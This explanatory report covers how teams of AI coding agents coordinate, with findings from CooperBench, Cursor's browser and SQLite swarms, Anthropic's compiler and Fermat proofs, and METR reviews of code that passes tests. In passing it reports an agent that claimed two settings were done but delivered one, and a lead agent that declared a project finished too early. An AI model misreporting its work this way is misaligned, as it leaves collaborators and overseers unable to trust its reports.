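The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent clearly said what it was doing but the other did not take this into account. They attributed 32% to broken commitments. For example, one agent promised to add two settings and reported that both were in place, but delivered only one. Its partner could not check because it had no access to the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an agent asking which approach its partner preferred and never getting an answer. With only 50 runs, the true share of wrong expectations could be from about 29% to 56%, so the order of the causes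 is uncertain.

The parser bug could arise in any of these ways. The Go agent might never mention that it had switched to bytes, a failure of communication. It might promise to convert the Java positions too, but not do it. Or it might announce the switch clearly, but the Java agent might keep counting characters. Requiring agents to announce changes to shared code would prevent only the failure of communication. After the merge, a test that runs a Java repair on a file with accented letters would catch the bug whatever its cause.

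### Newer models and shared code

The penalty has since shrunk. In May 2026, the benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), published a rerun of the full set with GPT-5.5. This time, the two equal agents shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's code. The rerun also included a team in which one agent led and the other assisted, with a task list and a shared notes file.

| Arrangement | Success | Median time |
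|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equals with shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and assistant | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The five-point gap between one agent and two equals is close to what chance could produce. Both the model and the access to code had changed, but a smaller set of CooperBench runs suggests that the access made the difference. On the same 50 tasks, pairs with messages alone completed 26%, a single agent 48%, and pairs with shared Git 56%. The harness also matters. With a different one, CooperBench found that two equals with shared Git completed 20 of 48 tasks (42%), while a single agent completed 28 of 50 (56%).

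Sharing code introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs of equal agents, both submitted identical code, which the CooperBench report attributes to agents copying from each other until only one feature was left. A lead agent avoids this by producing one combined version. It typically kept working for more than two minutes after its assistant had finished, merging the features and testing them again. The agents could usually write the features but had more trouble combining them. In 87% of the failures on teams with a lead, the combined code didn't load or run at all.

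The team also depended on its written records. It completed 31 of 50 tasks with both its shared notes and its task list, 15 of 46 without the notes, and 20 of 48 without the task list.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench researchers expect the solution to come from training models to collaborate, not from better prompts. Their rerun gives some reason to doubt this, since a lead, shared code and written notes removed the penalty without new training. But a lead with one assistant can read everything the assistant writes, which would be impossible in teams as large as those in the Cursor, Anthropic compiler and Fermat projects.

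Agents can also fail to cooperate even when they have the skill to do so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight leading models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Explicit procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate. Other models had the skill but did not share what they had, and a small incentive to share improved their results.

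### When more agents help

Software is hard for teams of agents, and some other kinds of work suit them much better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models in 260 configurations. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out the work and checks it, a decentralised team debates as equals, and a hybrid team combines the two. Teams generally had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the design used one, and every arrangement had the same total token budget.

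The table shows how much higher or lower the success rate was for the best and worst kinds of team, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
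| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial questions divide naturally among agents. One can follow the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Crafting tasks are hard to split up this way. A single agent makes a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents and used much of its budget on messages.

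A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the total number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

In a team of n agents, the number of links grows roughly in proportion to n if the team is organized as a tree, and to n² if every pair has to talk. An exponent of 1.724 is closer to the n² case. At that rate, doubling a large team more than triples the turns. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but the researchers fitted it to averages for teams of no more than four.

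The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it means that more turns leave each agent less room for its own work. This counts against teams, because people who add agents usually accept a larger bill. The coding result is also uncertain because each model attempted only 20 bugs per arrangement. That gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, although averaging over eight models narrows it.

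Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The threshold depends on a coefficient for how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's success rate. That coefficient is not statistically significant after the researchers correct for testing many effects, or when they allow for having only six benchmarks. A different and less surprising result remains significant under both corrections, namely that performance is generally higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The office tasks are also an exception to the threshold, since a single agent completed 62.9% of them and a decentralised team still did slightly better.

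The threshold has held up as a rough guide for newer models. In web research, GPT-5.2's score rose from 45% alone to 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 36% to 50%.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose by only about 10–30%.

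### Faults in the design of a team

Many failures begin before the agents exchange a message. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, which it sorts into three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent departs from its role, repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop |
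| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or ignores what another has told it |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The team stops too early or approves a wrong answer |

The problems with expectations, promises and messages in CooperBench nearly all belong to the middle group. A team whose agents communicated perfectly could still fail because its instructions gave two agents the same job, or because no agent checked the finished program. Cemri and colleagues redesigned the team in two experiments and raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%, but many failures remained. The runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Later models probably repeat steps and forget their roles less often, so each group's share of the failures may be different now.

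### When a single agent is the better choice

One agent is usually better for work whose steps have to follow one another, and for features that depend on the same code while it is still changing. It also uses less agent time. In the GPT-5.5 rerun, the lead worked for about 4 minutes 23 seconds and its assistant for 2 minutes 12 seconds, roughly 70% more agent time in total than a single agent needed. The team succeeded at about five more tasks per hundred, but it took longer to finish than the single agent did.

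In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose again. Total token use kept growing throughout, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean that the agents' work fits together.

Splitting the work along an obvious line, such as the boundary between repositories, may not work well. Each of the 120 tasks in *WideSWE* (2026) requires matching changes in several repositories, and the best of seven configurations completed 42.5% of them. Handling the repositories separately recovered some changes that agents had otherwise missed, but it did not raise overall success. Handling them together let agents use information from one repository to write and check changes in another.

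A team of agents makes more sense when a project is too large for one context window, when its parts depend little on one another, or when most of the work is reading. For the search tool, it would be best for one agent to add Go alone first, because adding the first new language shows whether the shared repair function needs to change. Once that agent has recorded that positions are measured in bytes and added a test with accented letters that every parser must pass, two others can add Rust and Java at the same time.

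## How large agent teams are organised

Companies have run teams of sixteen to about two thousand agents on a single program or proof. Nearly all the evidence on how to organise these teams comes from the engineers who built them, who also chose the tasks and graded most of the results. Their accounts are most useful on what went wrong, since a company has little reason to invent failures of its own product.

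### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, set its agents to write a web browser from scratch. Lin, the engineer in charge, recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the project began with a single agent. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a plan, and Lin kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and announced success when the browser was far from finished.

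Cursor then tried several agents with equal roles. A shared file listed what each agent was working on, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it, so no two could claim the same task. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's January 2026 announcement, Lin reports that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Even when locking worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

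Lin replaced the lock with a rule that let any agent read the file at any time but rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This ended the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems or made sure a whole feature worked. The file recorded which tasks were taken, but no agent was responsible for working out what the browser needed next.

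Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each did one task, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin writes that this solved most of the coordination problems, though his later account shows that the details took several attempts. In one version, a planner fixed the whole plan in advance, and the team could not adjust it until the slowest worker had finished. In the next, a single lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed and merged code, and judged whether the work was done. It began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin thinks this happened because it had too many duties.

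In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can create more subplanners. Planners give tasks to workers, each of which has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with the others. When a worker finishes, it writes a report on what it did, any concerns it has and any departures from the plan, and the harness delivers the report to the planner that requested the task. Workers therefore can't reach an agreement among themselves, as the paired agents in CooperBench had to, so a planner has to notice when their work doesn't fit together.

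Lin removed the judge after finding that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. He also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

The design deliberately lets some errors through. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, one typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady when some errors were allowed. He suggests that an agent should regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up for release.

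The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) reports from an interview with Lin that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. In Lin's demonstration, the browser loaded pages from Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly but usably. It could not yet run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because the agents had switched that part off while they worked on it. When Cursor announced the project, the automatic build was failing and the project had no build instructions, though Cursor soon addressed this. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", as quoted in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

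An early version, without JavaScript, had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for not asking for a full browser clearly enough. The search tool's first stage had the same problem, but with far less code to replace. In a later run with more detailed instructions, the agents split the program into many self-contained packages. This badly broke the code, but they had it working again within a few days. Few of the single-agent benchmarks require such a large redesign.

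### The same database under two organisations

In July 2026, Cursor compared the browser project's system with a redesigned one. The task, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, was to write a version of the database SQLite in the language Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet. Cursor graded the results with a test suite from the SQLite project that the agents didn't know existed. The suite contains millions of queries with their correct answers, and the score is the share of queries the new database answers correctly.

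Both systems used planners and workers, and Cursor ran each with the same four combinations of models. In two combinations, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, filled both roles. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned, and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. After four hours, the new system's scores ranged from 73% to 85% and the old system's from 11% to 77%. Cursor had stopped the old system's Grok 4.5 run before the end of its second hour because its conflicts were accelerating. All four of the new system's databases eventually passed the whole suite.

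Lin's counts of code, packages and conflicts differ much more than the scores.

| Measure | Models | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | About 970 |
| Merge conflicts, whole run | Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code | Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
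| Lines of engine code | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

With Fable 5 as planner, both systems' databases eventually passed every test, but the old system used six and a half times as much code. Less code for the same behaviour is usually easier to change, but Lin doesn't report testing this directly by asking either system to extend its database.

The old Grok 4.5 run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made roughly 1,900 commits in four hours, so it may still have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Most of the drop in conflicts therefore came from making far fewer commits, which fits Lin's view that most of the old run's commits were busywork. The experiment also hardly tested the new system at full speed, since it averaged about one commit every seven seconds and Cursor says the system can reach 1,000 per second.

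The comparison is better than most in this field because it kept the task, models and time limit the same. But Cursor changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show which changes mattered. Cursor also chose a task its old system was known to struggle with, and gives only one result for each combination. Outsiders can't check the counts in the table against the code Cursor published, because that code comes from another run, in which Opus 4.8 worked without a cheaper partner. The system also depends on how each model responds to its prompts. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model took emphasised wording so literally that its runs got out of control.

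Lin concludes from his cost figures that only a few moments in a large task need the strongest models, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. The run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went on workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, the run cost $1,339, of which only $411 went on workers, for what Lin calls similar quality. Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8 did, but its workers used several times as many, and the run cost substantially more. One possible reason is that a less detailed plan leaves the workers more to figure out.

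### Cursor's fixes, one by one

The old Grok 4.5 run produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries. Lin calls this "split-brain" design, in which two planners working without information about each other build the same thing in different ways. To prevent it, Cursor instructs planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to make sure that no two parts of the tree can decide the same question. In the example of the Go and Java parsers, the planner would have to choose between bytes and characters before giving the two languages to different agents. This works only if the planner identifies the choice before delegating.

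Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Cursor now has agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that relies on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. If two planners record contradictory decisions, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to be updated. Such a reference would also have warned the agent that replaced the search tool's parser and so deleted users' comments.

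Workers were also bad at resolving merge conflicts and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but now a neutral agent resolves them. Unlike the integrator Cursor had removed, this agent steps in only when two changes conflict, so other changes don't have to wait.

Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system. Git and Rust's package tool, Cargo, lock shared data while one process changes it. A single developer hardly notices the locks, but hundreds of agents would spend much of their time waiting for them. Every change passes through the new system, so it can detect collisions early and is a convenient place to enforce rules.

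One such rule deals with overgrown files. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file. Each added only a little, and none was responsible for its size. Workers can now flag a bloated file, and the system then blocks further commits to it until another agent has split it into smaller modules.

Agents were also reluctant to change core code, even when the design required it. Lin thinks they learned this caution from codebases that people worked on. The new system allows them to break things. If an agent thinks a core change is worthwhile, it makes the change, even outside its own task, and leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that runs into an error reads the comment and updates its part.

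A compiler catches only some of these breaks. If the search tool stored both kinds of position as whole numbers, the change from characters to bytes would compile without an error, and the Java parser would stay wrong. With a separate type for each, the compiler would reject the parser. This remedy therefore suits strict languages such as Rust, and designs that express their decisions in types.

Since errors can build up over a long run, Cursor has several agents review the work from different angles. One might see a worker's full record, another only its output and a third only the codebase, and the reviewers may run on different models. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of errors get past all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 30% do. Lin gives no figures for how much his reviewers' misses overlap, and using different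 models may not make those misses independent. In the product clones that Chauhan and colleagues tested, different models repeatedly left out the same safeguards.

Finally, the agents keep a folder of notes, the Field Guide, for later agents. Its index goes into every agent's prompt, and the only restriction is a limit on its length. Lin calls the results promising but gives no numbers. Controlled tests of similar instruction files found little or no benefit, though those tests used much smaller tasks.

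### Small contexts or many hands

Lin suspects that these teams benefit more from each agent's small context than from working in parallel. A single agent on a large project has to hold the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current piece in one context window. Lin thinks it either loses track of the project while concentrating on the piece, or does the piece badly because it is keeping track of the project. Separating planning from coding keeps the details out of the planner's window and lets each worker use its entire window for one task.

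The SQLite experiment doesn't test this idea, since both systems had planners and workers. A proper test would give the same model the same project and the same total number of tokens in four arrangements:

1. The full team, working in parallel.
2. The same planners and workers, running one at a time.
3. The full team, with each worker also receiving the planners' notes and the other workers' reports.
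4. One agent that does everything in a single long record, with compaction when the window fills up.

If short contexts explain the benefit, the second arrangement should produce code as good as the first, only more slowly, and both should do better than the other two. If the second does no better than the single agent, something about working in parallel must matter. If the third does as well as the first, dividing the roles helps for some reason other than keeping contexts short.

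The evidence is mixed. A single agent can use fresh contexts too, as the OpenAI and Anthropic tools do when they compact a record or send out sub-agents to read. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, adding text to an agent's record did not make its success fall faster as tasks grew, which counts slightly against Lin's explanation. Kim and colleagues found that teams did no better than one agent at fixing bugs, but those bugs would usually fit in one context window. Lin also credits the stacked reviews with much of the new system's quality, and a single agent's work could go through the same reviews.

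### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's compiler project had no planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

Each of Carlini's agents chose its own next task, usually the most obvious problem. To claim a task, the agent added a small text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted the first file and the other agent had to pick something else. Locks had failed for Cursor's agents, which all needed the same lock to update a single file. Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, so they rarely had to wait for one another.

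The harness started every session in a fresh container, with no memory of earlier sessions. Carlini therefore had the agents keep detailed notes on their progress, and he put most of his effort into the tests. The test program printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window. It also had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample so it could recognise its own regressions, but samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

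Dividing the work was easy while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was effectively one enormous test, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed to run, the problem was in one of the randomly selected files, and the agent could narrow down which. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took an additional search.

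Some agents specialised in jobs that the others neglected. One merged duplicate code, because agents often wrote functions that already existed, and others worked on speed, documentation and the overall design.

Towards the end, new features often began to break existing ones. Carlini responded with automatic tests on every commit and stricter rules against merging code that broke something. He still lists frequent breakage among the limitations he tried hard to overcome but could not, and concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. He doesn't separate the possible causes, which include a design that no longer suited the program, the lack of an agent in charge of it, and harder remaining problems. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, so a newer model might get further before the same thing happened.

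The compiler has other gaps. It has to call GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that step was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini considers the compiler's code reasonable but well below an expert's standard. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that an outside reviewer, Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, found the code more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler. A textbook design is less of an achievement than a new one, but it is some evidence that agents without a planner can keep to a coherent architecture when that architecture is well known.

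### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means writing out every step in a language like Lean so that a computer can check it. Like a software project, a formal proof consists of thousands of files that build on one another.

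Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete formalisation of the theorem, a proof of about 13 million lines that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which, and did the same work twice.

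The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform where many people's agents can work on the same proof. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). An agent can prove a large theorem by assuming several smaller ones that nobody has proved yet. Each smaller theorem becomes a task that any agent can work on without reading the rest of the project. Once agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the large theorem as proved too. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so the statements an agent relies on never change.

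This takes Parnas's idea of hiding decisions almost as far as it can go. A theorem's statement contains everything that other proofs may assume about it, so they don't depend on how the agent proved it. Interfaces between parts of a program are rarely this complete, as the mix-up between bytes and characters in the search tool showed.

The separation also solved a problem with merging work. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof forces the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, so agents have to merge their work one at a time. Chen and colleagues call the wait to merge the main bottleneck for earlier large teams, such as the one in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used thousands of agents to formalise material from 26 textbooks.

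Even with the platform, the agents had to keep track of the whole project. In an excerpt from their reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent checked another's estimate that a lemma, or intermediate result, would take days. It saw that the proof relied on one of the deepest steps of the project, which was estimated at months in the plan. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. People sometimes suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

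Lean and two independent programs checked the proof, and Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician leading a separate effort to formalise the theorem, confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The explanation of why the team succeeded, however, relies on accounts from Anthropic and from Prove2Me's designers, one of whom now works at Anthropic.

In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team needed 28.7 hours and a third as many output tokens, and that its proof was slightly under two million lines, one-seventh the length of the first. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. Anthropic prompted the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and prompted the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents organised everything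 else themselves.

The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Databases are built to handle many simultaneous changes, which Cursor's locked file could not do. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own Git branch and submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them. Each agent also had its own small virtual machine. When the agents had all shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

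The second team had a considerable head start. Its prompt listed the theorem and 59 milestones to prove on the way to it. It also got the definitions these statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. The first team had to find most of that structure itself. The second team also ran on a newer model, so its shorter time and proof can't be credited to the lead, the database or the number of agents. The run does show that a thousand agents can stay coordinated for more than a day with general-purpose tools, once someone has supplied the top levels of the plan.

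Other results on Prove2Me have the same limitation. Six agents formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines, while an earlier project outside the platform used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models and the new platform could each explain the difference, and that only testing the same model on both systems could separate the two effects.

### When nobody has settled the requirements

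All of these projects had a detailed description of the goal, and most had a machine that could check individual pieces of work.

| Project | Description of the goal | Check on each piece | Who divided the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Published web standards | Compiler and screenshots | Tree of planners |
| SQLite | 835-page manual | Compiler and agents' reviews | Tree of planners |
| C compiler | The C language and existing programs | Test suites and GCC | Each agent for itself |
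| Fermat, first proof | Published proofs | Lean | Agents, through a shared graph |
| Fermat, second proof | 60 formal statements | Lean | One lead agent |

Teams with very different structures succeeded, from a deep hierarchy to none at all, and companies have not agreed on one since. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. The table suggests that a clear goal and a reliable check matter more than the shape of the team. This is a conjecture, since there are only five cases and no failed projects for comparison, but events inside the projects support it. Carlini's agents got stuck when they moved from hundreds of small tests to one big one, and they recovered when he used GCC to break it up again.

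The browser had the weakest check, and its agents went wrong mostly on matters their instructions didn't cover. Lin reports that they worked on obscure features, and neglected speed until he explicitly demanded it. They also used outside libraries for parts they should have written themselves, because he had never specified which ones were allowed. Someone supervising a single agent might have corrected each of these mistakes within minutes, but here they spread through the work of hundreds of agents. Willison reports that nobody could redirect the system during a run, only stop it.

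Most commercial software starts with less guidance than a browser does. Suppose a company wants an application for booking meeting rooms but hasn't decided whether a booking belongs to a person or to a team. The planner has to pick one, and within an hour its workers have built that choice into the calendar, notifications and invoices. If the company later picks the other, Cursor's design documents and compiler errors could help the agents find all the affected code, but they wouldn't help anyone make the choice, because both versions compile and can pass their tests.

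Formal mathematics has a small version of this problem. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved formal statements were faithful to the original. On Prove2Me, a person therefore has to approve the main theorem, its definitions and the milestones before agents start work. The agents can then add thousands of smaller results without approval. A software team could similarly have people approve the main data structures, the interfaces and some examples of correct behaviour. But the company with the meeting rooms has no equivalent of the published statement a mathematician can check against, so it can't check its decision until people have used the application.

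Large teams could also make it less important to settle the requirements first. If agents can build a database in a few hours for $1,339, a company could commission two versions of its booking application, try both and throw one away. This works best before launch, because once customers have stored their bookings in one version, a replacement has to carry over all their data and suit the habits they have formed.

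Cursor's newer products again let people communicate with the agent team while it works. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a coordinator that keeps the context of a project for months and delegates to thousands of sub-agents. Since November 2026, an engineer, a designer and a product manager have each been able to direct a coordinator within the same project, as Khandelwal explains in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*. The people who know what customers want can then correct the agents sooner, but they can also give them contradictory instructions. The team needs some way to choose between these instructions, a decision Brooks would have left to one architect.

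## What tests do not check

The large agent teams did well when a machine could check each piece of work, and single agents also get much further when they can see which tests failed. If the checks miss a problem, the agent has to notice it on its own.

Tests detect wrong behaviour only if somebody thought to test for it. They seldom detect poor structure or duplicated work, because these often leave the program's output unchanged. For example, a search tool with two copies of the same function prints the same matches as a tool with one. Teams can add automatic checks for duplicated lines or oversized functions, but in SlopCodeBench, a measure of this kind barely predicted whether the agent's next change would work.

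A misread purpose is harder still to detect, because the agent may write its tests from the same misreading. Suppose a user wants to remove typing mistakes and asks for the search tool's automatic repairs to get rid of comparisons of a value with itself. Most of these comparisons are mistakes, so the agent makes the tool replace every "x != x" ("x is not equal to x") with "false". But most programming languages have one special number, the result of an undefined calculation, that is not equal to itself, and some programmers write "x != x" on purpose to detect it. The tool now disables their checks, but all the agent's tests pass because they only confirm that the comparisons are gone.

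Benchmarks depend on tests too. Epoch AI explains in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark, a set of 500 tasks from real projects, grades each solution with two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the fix and must now pass, and those in the second passed before and must still pass. Such tests can be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different correct solution. METR has studied the opposite error, in which the tests accept work that a project would reject.

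### Passing code that still needs work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python tool with 100,000. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. METR scored the agent's work automatically, using tests that the developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen. METR staff also judged whether the projects could merge the work without substantial changes.

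The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
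| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. Every submission had at least three of the five problems. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the average time the developers had taken to do a task from scratch. The agent's work was therefore useful, but less useful than passing the tests suggests.

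One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which can consist of several characters. The agent's version counts the units in the text by adding one to the number of breaks between them, so the count is always at least one, but it then checks whether the count is zero. No test can expose the useless check, because the line that handles a zero count never runs, but everyone who reads the function has to work out that the check does nothing.

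Four passing submissions is a very small sample. If half of all such work were fit to merge, METR would still have found none among four about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than most, and the agent used an early-2025 model in a basic harness.

### What maintainers would merge

For its second, larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 changes to these projects that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. It didn't tell them which changes came from a model.

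The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to account for their strictness. A model with a merge rate of 34%, for example, got an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after this adjustment. Without it, they rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, according to LeadDev.

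The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial across the whole range.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for functional errors, so the tests had missed wrong behaviour as well as bad style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher merge rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

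METR doesn't conclude that the agents can't do better. They had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. The study was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. All four passing submissions in the earlier study had too few tests.

The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution to only one task. But the tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. A maintainer can judge a change of that size by reading it, and it seldom raises questions of architecture.

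### Work that calls for judgment

METR's newer tests include work with no correct answer to compare against. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In an ordinary coding benchmark, the designers have already made those choices.

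Models also designed new AI evaluations for METR's November update, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America, citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while it rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard for an evaluation METR would use. If so, the models have improved a great deal but have not yet produced anything METR needs.

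Like software, an evaluation can run without errors and still be badly designed, because it measures the wrong thing. The ratings reflect one organisation's needs, and its researchers may be harder to please than the average customer.

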